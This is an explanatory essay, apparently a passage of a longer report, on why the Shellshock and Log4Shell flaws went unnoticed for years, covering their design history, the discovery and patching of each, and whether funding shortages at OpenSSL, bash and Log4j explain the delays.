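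Another user had raised the matter eight years earlier, after spending about three hours looking for the option. Chet Ramey (2006) replied that he thought the existing text was fine. It included a warning that a function and a variable with the same name could produce two environment entries with that name. A careful reader could have worked out from this that bash passed functions as environment variables, but not how it recognised them, because the text did not mention the characters `() {`.

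Ramey defended leaving the details of the function-export format out of the manual. "Function export is documented. The exact mechanism need not be," Ramey (2014) wrote in the mailing-list discussion. Programmers often leave such details out so that they can change them later without breaking anyone's work. Wheeler answers that a manual can describe how the current version works and warn that this may change. He also thinks the format was part of bash's connection to the outside world and that somebody should have reviewed it for security.

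Zalewski had "no doubt" that mentioning `() {` in a file of security notes would have exposed the flaw in less than twenty years. Wheeler (2014) agreed in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, and later added that writing the description might have been enough to alert whoever wrote it.

Zalewski's argument is plausible, but he was too confident, because the rule had been public since 1989. Ramey and Fox (1989) explained function export to other users on Usenet, an early network of public forums. Fox wrote that if bash found a string of the form `name=() {` in the environment, "then that is a function definition". Ramey showed a harmless example and called the format "a nice compromise".

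Twelve years later, Schaefer (2001), a developer of another shell, zsh, worked out the same rule by experiment in *export -f problem*. He wrote "Egad" when he found that the first four characters of a value decided whether bash made it a function. In his test, bash ignored a value without the space before the brace and turned one with the space into a function.

Neither message led anyone to the vulnerability. Documentation might have helped, because a manual has more readers than an old forum post. But both messages described only how bash recognised a function. Readers would still have had to ask what bash did with the rest of the text, or realise that some of the variables came from strangers.

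### The sudo fix of 2004

Sudo lets chosen users run particular commands with an administrator's powers. Ten years before Shellshock, its developer knew that a hostile user could exploit this feature of bash. The sudo project published an alert explaining that bash turned any variable whose value began with `()` into a function.

A user could give a function the same name as a program that an administrator's script called. The script would then run the user's function instead of the program, with the administrator's powers. Version 1.6.8p2 of sudo prevented this by removing variables that contained functions before it started the script. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2004-1051* (2004), is dated 18 November 2004.

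Not everyone took the report seriously. Red Hat's *CVE-2004-1051* states, "We do not consider this to be a security issue". In August 2014 a sudo user was still complaining that the program removed functions, calling this a security bug. Miller (2014) replied in *security bug -- sudo undefines functions in environment* that the real security bug was letting such functions into an administrator's shell. He wrote this on 3 August, 40 days before Chazelas reported Shellshock.

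Sudo's filter also blocked Shellshock, because it removed variables based on their values. Chazelas knew of no other program that did this. Web servers had little reason to copy it, since the 2004 attack worked only if the attacker could choose a variable's name. A visitor to a website might create a function called `HTTP_COOKIE`, but no script would call it. The sudo alert did not mention that bash would run commands placed after the function even if nothing called the function.

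Bash had a similar precaution. It ignored exported functions when it ran setuid, meaning with the powers of a different user from the one who had started it. So bash's developers also knew that importing functions could be unsafe, but they had applied the precaution only where one user might attack another on the same machine.

The older shell ksh avoided the problem because it did not import functions. Wheeler reports that its developers left this feature out deliberately but does not give their reason, which may have had nothing to do with security. In September 1989 Ramey presented function export as an advantage of bash over ksh.

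### A program that nobody thought to audit

Security researchers might have connected these facts if they had been studying bash, but hardly any were. Zalewski wrote that before Shellshock, most people would have thought auditing bash no more worthwhile than auditing `/bin/uname`, a tiny program that prints the name of the operating system. He doubted that any security engineers followed the development of bash, which had a single maintainer.

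According to Chazelas, shell scripts are notoriously hard to write safely, so people who worried about shells examined the scripts and trusted the shell that ran them. He thinks a researcher looking for vulnerabilities in bash itself would probably have found this one. Listing the places where bash gets its input would have led them to the environment, and the precaution for setuid programs would have pointed to function imports in particular. Zalewski (2014), in *Healing the bash fork*, likewise thought that a manual audit or fuzzing would have had a good chance of finding it.

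The feature was also little known. Wheeler had used bash every day since about 1995 without hearing of it, and Zalewski had written a lot of bash code without realising that functions could be exported. But Simmons reported in *Issues with exported functions* (2014) having "literally hundreds" of exported functions, and pointed out that many libraries for completing half-typed commands relied on the feature. A search of the source code in Debian, a version of Linux, turned up some uses, mainly in programs that run tests.

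These users knew more about function export than most security researchers did. But they had no reason to put an extra command after a function's closing brace, so they would not have found the flaw even through heavy use.

### How Chazelas found it

Chazelas was not a professional security researcher. Chazelas (2014), in *Stéphane Chazelas*, traces the idea that led him to Shellshock to a vulnerability he had reported in July 2014 in glibc, a library that most Linux programs use. That vulnerability involved the environment variables that set a user's language. Under certain conditions, it let people get around SSH's restriction to a single command, and some of bash's behavior made it worse. He did not find Shellshock by reading bash's code or watching an attack.

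That made Chazelas think of a common SSH setting. Many servers accept any variable from a user whose name begins with `LC_`, so that people can keep their own language when they log in to another machine. He remembered that bash could also receive functions through the environment, and wondered what would happen if someone sent a function in one of those variables.

He nearly dropped the idea, because the worst result he could see was a user defining a function with a name such as `LC_something`, which no script would ever call. For the same reason, the sudo problem had seemed irrelevant to web servers. Then he wondered how bash read the function, and guessed that it might do so in "the very simplest way", which would be a serious security hole.

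On the morning of 12 September he tried it with harmless commands. He had misremembered the format and thought the parentheses were part of the variable's name, so his first successful test put the extra command in the name, and bash ran it. He then put a command in the value, after the closing brace, and bash ran that too. The second result was much worse, because far more programs let strangers choose a variable's value than its name. He confirmed that the flaw could be reached through a web server and reported it the same afternoon.

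Schaefer knew the format in 2001, and sudo's developer also knew that a hostile user might exploit it. Chazelas found the bug because he asked how the import code worked and tested his guess.

### Why the first patch failed

Ramey had a patch ready within six hours of the report, but it was "easily bypassed", according to Chazelas's timeline. He and a small group then privately discussed several revisions and whether to protect the import feature more broadly. The version they released on 24 September made bash stop at the end of the function definition. In the example above, bash would still define `greet` but would no longer print "goodbye".

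After the patch, bash still parsed every variable whose value began with `() {`. A visitor could still send a website a header that bash would turn into a function called `HTTP_COOKIE`. Nobody was likely to call that function, but bash had to parse the visitor's text to create it. In *OK, rebuild bash and deploy*, Zalewski identified two assumptions behind the patch: that parsing a function could have no side effects on the commands that followed, and that the parser, which nobody had designed to handle hostile input, was free of the usual programming errors.

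The first assumption was proved wrong after about seven hours, when Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, found text that left the parser in a bad state, so that it created an unwanted file and garbled the next command. Ramey fixed that error on 26 September. By then other people had found memory errors in the parser, and Zalewski soon found two more flaws, one almost as serious as the original.

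Fixing the errors one at a time would have meant making the whole parser safe for untrusted input, and bash 4.3 had about 116,000 lines of code. Zalewski thought the people who prepared the first patch should have expected this, because complicated parsers written without security in mind tend to fail once researchers examine them. Only a few people knew about the flaw before its disclosure, and he wondered whether the secrecy had prevented a more thoughtful review.

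Florian Weimer of Red Hat posted a different kind of patch on 25 September. Bash would now import a function only from a variable whose name had a special beginning and ending. This reserved a separate set of names, or namespace, for functions. Ramey adopted the idea two days later with a slightly different ending, so bash now exports the example as:

```
BASH_FUNC_greet%%=() { echo hello; }
```

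A web visitor can choose the value of `HTTP_COOKIE` but cannot change its name to one beginning with `BASH_FUNC_`. While considering this approach, Ramey (2014) explained in *Issues with exported functions* that an attacker would now have to create variables "with arbitrary names as well as values". Someone who can do that can usually take control through `PATH` anyway. Bash's parser still contained errors, but strangers' text no longer reached it by this route. According to Chazelas, most people had had time to install the new protection before Zalewski disclosed his two flaws. Wheeler's biggest remaining worry was systems that nobody updates quickly, including some with no workable way to receive updates.

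The developers of NetBSD and FreeBSD, two other Unix-like systems, went further and switched off function imports unless a user asked for them. Scripts that relied on automatic imports would then stop working until someone changed them, whereas Weimer's approach let most of them keep working. Wheeler would have preferred to combine both measures.

Fox could have used a reserved prefix in 1989 too. The shell rc uses the prefix `fn_` for a similar feature, and Wheeler recommends separate names whenever programs share something like the environment, because they also prevent accidental clashes. Fox could have chosen a prefix for that reason without foreseeing the web. His code would still have run anything after the closing brace, but web visitors could not have reached that code.

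## Why did a dangerous Log4j feature pass as safe for eight years?

Log4Shell came from three features of Log4j and one of Java, each of which did roughly what its designers wanted, rather than from a forgotten check like Seggelmann's in OpenSSL. The Apache Software Foundation calls the flaw a combination of "intentionally designed features (as opposed to mistakes or bugs)". That description is debatable for one of the features, as its history shows, but it helps explain why the danger went unrecognized for so long. Users noticed the odd behavior as early as 2014, but they reported it as a nuisance and Log4j's maintainers treated it as one.

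### Lookups in configuration files

With Log4j, a developer adds a line to the program for each kind of event that the log should include, such as a failed login at an online shop:

```
logger.info("Login failed for " + username);
```

A separate configuration file controls where the entries go and how they look. An administrator might choose this pattern:

```
%d ${sys:user.name}: %m
```

Here `%d` stands for the date and `%m` for the message. The part between them is a lookup. The prefix before the colon selects the kind of lookup, and the rest names the value to fetch, in this case the account the program runs under. Other prefixes fetch environment variables or details of the Java version.

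Lookups in this file were fairly safe, because only developers and administrators could edit it. The manual described them as a way to add values "to the Log4j configuration at arbitrary places", so a reader had no reason to connect them with anything a visitor might type.

### How lookups spread to messages

A developer with no connection to the project traced what happened next through Log4j's public records, in a history reposted on CSDN (2021), a Chinese site for programmers. On 19 October 2011, nine months before the first public release of Log4j 2, the project added code that built each log entry in two main steps. Log4j first put the date and the message into the pattern:

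```
2021-11-24 ${sys:user.name}: Login failed for alice
```

Then it replaced any lookups in the whole line:

```
2021-11-24 webshop: Login failed for alice
```

Now suppose a visitor enters `${java:os}`, a harmless lookup for the name of the operating system, instead of a username. After the first step the line is:

```
2021-11-24 ${sys:user.name}: Login failed for ${java:os}
```

The administrator wrote one of these lookups and a stranger wrote the other, but nothing in the line shows which is which. Log4j inserted the message before replacing lookups, so it replaced both. Piotr Karwasz, who chairs the committee that runs Apache's logging projects, called this order "inverted" in a 2025 talk, *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?* If Log4j had replaced the administrator's lookups first, the stranger's text would have gone into the log unchanged. Later versions moved this code to another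 part of the program but still carried out lookups in messages.

Log4j's support for lookups in messages was deliberate, although the code on its own looks like a mistake. The change that added the code also included a test that logged the message "This is a test for ${ctx:MyKey}" and required the log to contain "This is a test for Apache".

OpenSSL's tests had missed Heartbleed because none of them sent a false length. Log4j had a test for the dangerous behavior, but it counted that behavior as correct, so changing the order of the steps would have made the test fail. The test used only a message that its author had written. According to CSDN, no test at that point put a lookup into a value supplied separately from the message. The test was also in a file about text replacement, although the project already had a test file for the changed part of the program.

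At this stage the feature was probably not very dangerous. A stranger could alter a log entry or get an environment variable copied into it, but could not normally read the log.

### One log file for each web application

The third feature began with a question that Woonsan Ko sent to Log4j's mailing list on 17 July 2013. He wanted servers that run several web applications to write each application's log entries to a separate file. Log4j could already use a lookup to choose a file, but Ko needed one that would identify the application.

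JNDI could do this because Java servers use it as an internal directory where applications look up their settings by name. Logback, a rival logging library, already used JNDI for a similar purpose. Ko could instead have had each application label its own work, but he would have had to add code to set the labels and to copy them whenever an application started a separate thread, a strand of work that runs alongside the others.

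Ralph Goers (2013), one of Log4j's maintainers, replied that Ko would need a new JNDI plug-in and wrote, "This should be easy to do". He suggested opening a feature request and said a patch "would be great". Ko supplied both the same day. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the Log4j team reviewed the patch and added it to the code on 18 July, one day after the original question.

The messages are about how to sort log entries, how logback did it and what happens in separate threads. In the feature request, LOG4J2-313, Ko asked for JNDI lookups "in the configuration". Neither he nor Goers mentioned lookups in messages, connections to other machines or security. They had little reason to for Ko's purpose, because an administrator would write the lookup and the answer would come from the same server.

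Log4j's code also seemed to be written for local use. It normally added a prefix to the requested name so that JNDI would search the server's own directory. But it added no prefix if the name contained a colon, according to manual text reproduced in a later patch, *Disable JNDI by default* (Goers, 2021). Full network addresses contain colons, so a lookup could also send JNDI to another machine.

Ko's patch was only 17 kilobytes long and didn't include the code that applied lookups to messages, which had already been in Log4j for 21 months. Someone who reviewed only the patch would have seen a small plug-in for configuration files. To see the danger, they would have had to know that Log4j also carried out lookups in messages, which the manual did not explain.

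### From a log message to outside code

The fourth feature was part of Java. JNDI can query several kinds of directory, including those that use LDAP (Lightweight Directory Access Protocol), which organisations commonly use to look up staff and user accounts. An LDAP server could return a reference to Java code stored elsewhere, and older versions of Java would download and run that code by default. The Apache Software Foundation notes that JNDI and LDAP were each about six years older than Log4j, and that this part of JNDI had become less common.

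Sophos' *Inside the code* follows a single message through the program. In outline, this is what happened:

1. An application passed Log4j a message that contained text from a stranger.
2. Log4j searched the message for the characters that mark a lookup.
3. It read the prefix, found that the lookup was for JNDI, and passed on the name.
4. JNDI contacted the machine given in the name, and Java could then load and run code from outside.

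The stranger needed only a way to get text into the log, not an account or any knowledge of the application. Examples in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* include a username field, a search box and a chat message in the game Minecraft. According to JFrog's *Log4j Log4Shell 0-Day Vulnerability* (2021), most log messages include some user input, and developers rarely clean it first because they consider logging it extremely safe.

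Even developers who worried about such input could easily have thought they were protected. Many knew about SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. The usual defense is to pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it treats the text only as data. Log4j 2 had something that looked very similar:

```
logger.info("Login failed for {}", username);
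```

The username is now a parameter, a separate value that Log4j puts in place of the braces. But Log4j inserted the parameter before searching for lookups, so it still carried out a lookup in the username. A user demonstrated this in *Only allow lookups in message, not in parameters*, a request on the Apache Software Foundation's issue tracker for Log4j. The user passed `${java:os}` as a username and expected those characters in the log, but Log4j wrote "Mac OS X 10.16" and the processor type instead. The tracker lists the request as a "minor" improvement.

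Checking each value before logging it might not have helped either. According to CSDN, several harmless-looking fragments could form a lookup once Log4j joined them. The developer who wrote the logging line had followed the normal rule for untrusted input, so a reviewer of that application would probably have approved it.

### Complaints about altered logs

The first known complaint came on 25 November 2014, four months after the general release of Log4j 2.0. In *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, Moritz löser reported a conflict with Apache Camel, a program for connecting other programs. Camel used its own placeholders, such as `${date:now:...}`, and sometimes wrote them to the log. Log4j treated them as its own date lookups, could not process them and reported an error.

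In the issue, LOG4J2-905, löser complained that "nobody knows what kind of strings are allowed". He also noticed that switching to Log4j from another logging library could break a working program. He asked for a way to disable all lookups and apparently wanted them off by default. But he called the effect on his own system "no production issue", because Camel logged these strings only when he was looking for faults.

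The Log4j team took about a year and a half to respond to the issue. A developer then proposed a new option for the message part of the pattern in a comment on the Apache Software Foundation's issue tracker. Administrators could use it to turn lookups off for Camel's messages and "leave it enabled for others". The project adopted this approach in August 2016. From version 2.7, an administrator could write `%m{nolookups}` instead of `%m`.

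That option would have blocked the usual form of Log4Shell, but only for people who added it to every relevant pattern in every application, and few had reason to. The tracker lists the issue as an "improvement" and links it to a task called "Help Apache Camel project to upgrade". This suggests that the maintainers saw a compatibility problem, which the option did solve for Camel.

In 2017, Carter Kozak asked for a single switch to turn off message lookups in *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups*, because he didn't want to change each pattern separately. He didn't explain in his short request why he wanted to disable them. The maintainers added the switch in version 2.10.0 that November, as issue LOG4J2-2109, but left message lookups on by default. The manual also gave the wrong name for the environment variable that controlled the switch, and nobody corrected it.

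Another user ran into the feature in 2019, when a program that logged two-megabyte replies from a server kept losing its connection. Some replies contained more than 3,000 pieces of text such as `${Project}`. Log4j tried to interpret each one, which took so long that the server closed the connection. The user described the problem in a blog post, "The Ghost in the logging framework", and recommended the option from 2016.

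These users had all discovered that text from outside Log4j's configuration could make Log4j do something. But the text came from ordinary software, and they saw an error or a delay. To recognise a vulnerability, they would have had to ask what else a lookup could do and who else could put one in a log. Similarly, in 2001 Schaefer worked out how bash recognised functions but not how someone might abuse this.

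CSDN reports that a search of the manual, bug reports, code comments, blog posts and questions on programming forums found no suggestion of a security concern before November 2021. Some people may have worried privately, as CSDN acknowledges, but the lack of public discussion makes it unlikely that the maintainers dismissed a clear public warning.

The documentation did little to help people make the connection. The first hint appeared in May 2016 on a page about performance, which said that messages containing `${` created temporary objects. The first direct description of lookups in messages was a paragraph that a user contributed in December 2020. It explained how to turn these lookups off but did not mention any danger. Log4j released it in March 2021, nine months before Log4Shell became public.

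### The Black Hat talk

Meanwhile, on 3 August 2016, security researchers Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed at Black Hat, a large security conference in the United States, how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code of their choice. According to the Apache Software Foundation, the presentation included a recommendation "not to do exactly what log4j was doing". The Log4j project settled the Camel complaint 19 days later and left lookups in messages on by default.

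According to the Foundation's account, the advice never reached Log4j's maintainers, "for whatever reason", so there is no evidence that they considered it and decided it did not apply. The advice was aimed at programs that passed untrusted names to JNDI, and a maintainer who thought of JNDI lookups as a feature of configuration files would not have recognised Log4j as one of them. To recognise it, the researchers would have had to know that a logging library carried out lookups in its messages.

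People could also easily see the danger as a problem in Java. Even after Log4Shell, the Foundation wrote that the "potential vulnerability" was in JNDI, and that Log4j had supplied the code that made it exploitable. The Board lists further public research from 2017 and 2019 on JNDI attacks, so the talk was not the only chance to connect such attacks to Log4j.

Java's developers changed JNDI so that, by default, it no longer loaded code from an arbitrary address that an LDAP server supplied. The change came in versions 6u211, 7u201, 8u191 and 11.0.1, and it blocked the simplest form of Log4Shell on up-to-date systems. JFrog traces the LDAP change to 8u191, although Rapid7, a security company, relayed early advice that the older version 8u121 already gave protection.

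The new default affected only the last of the four steps. Log4j still carried out lookups in messages, and JNDI still contacted other machines. JFrog warned that an attacker could use those connections to extract private information, including access keys in environment variables. In some applications, an attacker could also run commands by misusing Java code already installed, such as code from the popular web server Tomcat. Java's change made attacks harder on many systems, but programs running up-to-date Java could still be vulnerable.

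### Chen's report and the incomplete fixes

Chen Zhaojun's email reached Apache on 24 November 2021, a day short of seven years after löser's complaint. The email included a description of the flaw, the location of the vulnerable code, a sample attack and screenshots. The Apache Software Foundation says the finder discovered the flaw by reading the code, but doesn't say why he was reading that part.

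The maintainers discussed the report the same day and judged it serious, according to Karwasz. Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, recalled in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that some of them saw at once that it was a security bug but did not realise how big it was until they had worked out how an attacker could use it.

Five days after Chen's report, a maintainer opened a public issue on the Apache Software Foundation's tracker, proposing to disable lookups in messages by default. The maintainer did not mention security, but called the lookups "confusing" and wrote that searching every message for them wasted computing time. The team had also searched GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share code and answer questions, and found no sign that anyone used the feature. A writer on CSDN suspects that these arguments were a cover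 for an urgent security fix. They were still good arguments, and users had made most of them years earlier.

Developing the fix in public risked revealing the flaw. According to Karwasz, users noticed on 9 December that the proposed change fixed a security problem. The Board considers it a reasonable hypothesis that BoundaryX, the company behind the WeChat post, learned of the flaw from the trial version of the fix, but could not verify this. Apache had planned a 72-hour vote on the release, but it completed the vote on a second trial version in seven hours and published version 2.15.0.

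Three more releases followed that month:

| Version | What it changed | Problem that remained or came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Turned off lookups in messages by default and restricted JNDI | Some unusual configurations still let untrusted text reach JNDI (public on 14 December) |
| 2.16.0 | Removed lookups in messages and turned off JNDI by default | A lookup that led back to itself could make a program fail (18 December) |
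| 2.17.0 | Stopped these endless lookups | Someone who could edit the configuration could make Log4j run outside code (28 December) |
| 2.17.1 | Closed that route | |

The problem with 2.15.0 arose because the configuration could bring untrusted text into the log. An administrator could use a lookup in the pattern to add, say, the name of the visitor's browser to every log entry. The application stored that name in a table called the thread context, where Log4j looked it up. Since the visitor's browser supplied the name, the name could itself contain a lookup, which Log4j would then carry out. Turning off lookups in messages did not prevent this, because the text arrived through the pattern.

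The switch added in 2017 had the same weakness, although early advice had recommended it to people who could not upgrade immediately. Matt Sicker (2021), in *Slf4j shields from Log4shell via log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups=true*, warned that it was not enough for such configurations. He still considered the switch important on older versions, because lookups in messages were "a fairly broken 'feature'" even apart from the vulnerability.

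The maintainers went further and deleted the feature (Goers, *Remove support for Lookups in messages*). Goers's separate patch of 11 December turned off JNDI throughout Log4j unless an administrator enabled it. Together these changes undid the 2011 and 2013 additions for almost everyone. Bash's maintainer had similarly limited which text could reach the parser, after attempts to fix individual errors failed.

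Grobmeier explained that many people were suddenly reading the code, and that a number of the later fixes dealt with errors they had found that were unrelated to Log4Shell. The last problem in the table was much less serious than Log4Shell, because the attacker first needed to be able to change a configuration file. SLF4J's *Comments on the log4shell(CVE-2021-44228) vulnerability* makes the same distinction about a flaw in logback, noting that "the point of injection matters a lot" because putting text in a log message takes no special privileges.

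### Why the maintainers had kept it

The comments from 2016 show that the developers expected some users to want lookups in messages. Given that assumption, an option to turn lookups off was a sensible compromise, because it let Camel's users solve their problem without breaking anyone else's logs. Nobody seems to have tested the assumption until November 2021, when the maintainers searched for users of the feature and found none.

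Karwasz's broader explanation is that features attract users but also give attackers more ways to reach a program. He says volunteers who maintain open-source software have "the right to their features in exchange for their work", which makes it awkward for colleagues to remove them. He advises other projects to "learn to say NO (intelligently)". Karwasz began contributing to Log4j in January 2022, so he is explaining other people's decisions. But his account fits what happened to Ko's request, which the project accepted within a day because it was useful and easy to add, and came with the code.

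In 2018 the project started a new branch, Log4j 3, to move optional parts such as JNDI into separate packages. Most installations would then have had no JNDI code unless someone added it. The maintainers didn't finish this separation until September 2024.

### Whether a security review would have caught it

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have found the flaw, if the reviewer had enough experience with the security implications of JNDI. It added that the volunteers who ran the project had no resources for such a review. The Board also reported a view that training in secure programming might have kept the developers from introducing the flaw.

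Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught this vulnerability, though an extensive audit might have. This is plausible for the tools in ordinary use at the time, because Log4j did not crash when it carried out a lookup, and the result counted as correct in its own test suite. But the claim was too strong for automated testing in general, since testers later adapted fuzzers to find the flaw.

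Chen found the flaw by reading the code, which gives some support to the Board's conclusion about human review. But he read it in 2021, after years of public research into JNDI attacks. The Apache Software Foundation says few people in 2013 knew JNDI could be combined with other software in this way. A reviewer then would have needed unusual knowledge of JNDI, and would also have had to look beyond Ko's patch to the code from 2011. The same review would have been considerably easier after the Black Hat talk.

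A reviewer could also have spotted the problem without knowing how JNDI loaded code, by asking whether a stranger's text should be able to make a logging library contact another machine. Developers ask questions like this when they write a threat model, which describes who might attack a program and which of its inputs an attacker could control. One technology company told the Board that threat models and security reviews of the design might have prevented events like Log4Shell.

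Log4j's developers now have such a document, the Apache Software Foundation's threat model for its logging projects. It separates inputs that developers control from those that may come from users. It also tells administrators to use lookups only with trusted data sources, and warns that the thread context may contain user-supplied text.

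## Did a shortage of money and maintainers hide the flaws?

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Log4j's volunteers had no resources for a security review. The best-known explanation for Heartbleed is similarly that a few underpaid people maintained software that much of the world relied on. This is a fair description of the projects, but it is harder to show that more money would have exposed the flaws sooner, because well-funded companies used the same code and missed them too.

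### OpenSSL's donations and contracts

Most of what the public knows about OpenSSL's finances comes from Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project through a company called the OpenSSL Software Foundation. Days after the disclosure, Marquess (2014) wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* that donations came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation earned most of its income from contracts, although people often quote the donations figure as if it were the whole budget. The foundation sold technical support and hired out OpenSSL's developers at $250 an hour. Its total revenue stayed below $1 million in each of its first five years.

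Stephen Henson, who reviewed the heartbeat code, was the only team member without another job. Before the foundation existed, Marquess found that he earned more than five times as much as Henson did, as an ordinary military consultant. He wrote that contracts had since done much to correct this, and that Henson could have earned much more if he had been willing to neglect OpenSSL.

By April 2014 the foundation had signed contracts worth about $100,000, or roughly 400 hours at its usual rate, but nobody was free to work on them. Some clients asked whether more money would help. Marquess expected OpenSSL always to be short of people, because few programmers had the skills and temperament for the work and other employers competed for them. But he thought the project needed at least six full-time developers who did not have to look for contracts.

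OpenSSL was short of money years before Heartbleed. Levitte (2004), in *Fundraising for OpenSSL development*, asked users to pay for him to work on the library more or less full time. He calculated that about 160 people giving $100 each would cover what he needed.

### Volunteers at bash and Log4j

Bash had a paid developer at the beginning. According to Computerworld's *The A-Z of Programming Languages*, Richard Stallman told Brian Fox, then a Free Software Foundation employee, to write a shell after a volunteer had promised one and produced nothing. Fox was probably still on the payroll when he added function export in 1989, so a lack of pay is unlikely to explain the original mistake.

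Bash's later maintainer, Chet Ramey, described himself in his chapter of *The Architecture of Open Source Applications* as a volunteer with a job at Case Western Reserve University. Redgate's *Chet Ramey* calls him bash's "solo maintainer" and says he managed the university's network engineering and security group. He therefore had little time for bash, but he was familiar with computer security.

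*The long history of log4j* (Grobmeier, 2025) traces Log4j to SEMPER, a publicly funded European Union project of the 1990s that developed secure tools for electronic commerce. By the time of Log4Shell, Log4j depended on people's spare time. Apache Logging Services' *Log4j Support*, a page for users that predates the disclosure, states that none of the developers were "directly paid to work on" the project, although some employers let staff contribute or assigned them tasks. Several developers also accepted sponsorship from individual users.

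The Cyber Safety Review Board found that open-source developers often have full-time jobs and choose tasks that suit their interests and skills, which may not include security. But it also found that Apache had clear procedures for checking, testing and approving new code. Ko's JNDI patch went through those procedures, but Log4j lacked someone with the time and specialist knowledge to examine more than the patch itself.

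### How a lack of money could have prolonged the delay

The best argument for blaming money is that OpenSSL's contracts, with very few exceptions, specified a result for the customer and did not pay for code review, security work or refactoring (reorganising working code to make it simpler). Marquess lists four kinds of contract: support, new features, adapting OpenSSL to a customer's own systems, and FIPS 140-2 validation, which is US government approval for encryption software.

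Refactoring OpenSSL might have helped to expose Heartbleed. Its code was so indirect that commercial scanners lost track of the sender's data, and Wheeler recommends simplifying code so that both people and tools can analyse it. Customers had little reason to pay for this work, because simpler code would have benefited everyone, including their competitors. A company that ordered support for a new kind of processor got something it could use at once.

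Some of the contract money may even have made the code worse. US Department of Defense agencies supported FIPS validation for a decade, and Marquess thought this work distorted existing code to satisfy arbitrary requirements. He also complained that it took developers away from improving OpenSSL itself.

New features could require almost no work from a project at first. Seggelmann and Ko each wrote the code for the feature they proposed, but the projects then had to review it and maintain it for years.

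Apache Logging Services said a request for a change to Log4j could succeed if someone supplied the code, a developer found the request interesting, or someone sponsored a developer to do the work. All three depended on somebody wanting the change. Lookups in messages had few if any users, but there was little demand to remove them because they inconvenienced hardly anyone.

The developers' appeals for sponsorship describe this neglected work. In *Become a sponsor to Volkan Yazıcı*, Yazıcı mentions plenty of Log4j code that he would like to remove or rewrite. In *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker*, Sicker suggests $50 a month for handling contributions, most of which arrive without tests, and $500 for maintaining Log4j's core, which he says only a few people dare to touch. The code that replaced lookups in messages was part of that core.

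Log4j 3's slow move of JNDI into a separate package also fits this argument. The project finished the move only while some maintainers had public funding for the first time. This timing does not prove that the money made the difference, but it is what one would expect if unpaid developers had kept putting the work off.

### Why money is not enough of an explanation

Heartbleed is hard to explain this way, because Henson was the one developer who worked on OpenSSL full time. He may have been overworked, and a second paid reviewer might have caught the missing check. But Seggelmann knew the standard well and still overlooked the omission twice. More reviewing time would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask what happened when a message's stated length was false.

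Marquess made a similar point at the end of his essay, even though he was asking for money. Multinational companies and government agencies used OpenSSL and did not report the flaw. Many security researchers had examined the library closely, and any of them would have gained professional credit from finding the flaw. He wrote that the real mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often".

The companies that sold products containing OpenSSL or Log4j could have paid for their own audits. An audit by one large user could have protected all the others, but each user could hope that somebody else had done one. This was still a failure to spend money on review, but the users had the money, so a project's own lack of funds is weak evidence that little was available to examine its code.

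Paying developers does not reliably ensure that flaws are found quickly either. In July 2020 the security company Check Point disclosed SIGRed, a vulnerability in the Windows DNS server, which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. When the server processed a certain kind of reply, it could allocate too little memory and write past the end of it. An attacker could use this to take control of the server. Check Point dated the flaw to about 17 years earlier, so it stayed hidden about twice as long as Log4Shell. It was also in a parser that handled untrusted input, and it scored 10 out of 10 for severity.

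Microsoft could afford to review this code, so SIGRed shows that even a rich company can miss a serious flaw for this long. It doesn't show that Microsoft's spending achieved nothing, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar flaws its staff found and fixed before release. The source code was also closed, which made flaws harder for outsiders to find than in OpenSSL.

The flaws lasted longer in the open-source projects with fewer resources, as the funding explanation would predict. OpenSSL had contract income and a full-time developer, and its flaw was found soonest. Log4j had a team of volunteers, while bash, whose flaw lasted longest, had a single volunteer. But OpenSSL was also security software that researchers had an obvious reason to attack, whereas hardly anyone thought of auditing bash. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of money from the effect of attention.

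Christian Grobmeier, one of Log4j's developers, doubted that money was the problem. He told The Record that better funding would not necessarily have led anyone to find Log4Shell, and that it was "not at all clear" that funding would find every vulnerability. He was partly defending the Apache Software Foundation, which does not employ developers to work on its projects. But he said he would have liked security researchers to examine Log4j earlier, and he wanted more of the companies that used it to help develop it.

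Volkan Yazıcı gave a different reason why the dangerous feature survived. In a message of 11 December 2021, reported by SegmentFault, he complained that people were criticising the maintainers for unpaid work on a feature they disliked but had to keep for backward compatibility, so that existing programs would still work after an upgrade. On this account, extra working hours would not have changed the decision to keep the feature.

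But the volunteer maintainers could have checked years earlier whether any programs depended on the feature. The search in November 2021, which found none, was a small job. A paid maintainer would have been more likely to do it, but would still have needed a reason to look.

### What the new money paid for

In the first week after Heartbleed was disclosed, about 200 people gave OpenSSL a total of roughly $9,000, enough for 36 hours of work at the OpenSSL foundation's own rate. On 24 April 2014, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which thirteen companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years. OpenSSL's eventual share was about $550,000, equal to 275 years of donations at the rate before Heartbleed.

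According to OpenSSL (2023), the Initiative paid two people to work full time for three years and also paid for a security audit. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* identifies the two as Henson and Andy Polyakov, and says the Initiative made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years. OpenSSL removed the TLS heartbeat during this period. Contracts had rarely covered that kind of work, although Rich Salz, the developer who removed it, was not one of the two the Initiative funded.

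The Initiative also paid for ways of finding flaws in other people's code. It gave $192,000 to Frama-C, the strict analysis tool that Regehr thought would have flagged Heartbleed, and $60,000 to Hanno Böck's Fuzzing Project. After Shellshock, it offered Ramey help.

OpenSSL was grateful for the Initiative's money but regarded it as a temporary measure. It had tried selling work on particular features, but this brought no reliable income. In 2023 it still depended on sponsors whose contributions varied from year to year. It had also lost its most experienced developer, and money could not quickly produce a replacement who knew the code as well. OpenSSL's *Steve Henson* (2017) announced that Henson was leaving for personal reasons and noted that he had made more changes to the code than anyone else "by a wide margin".

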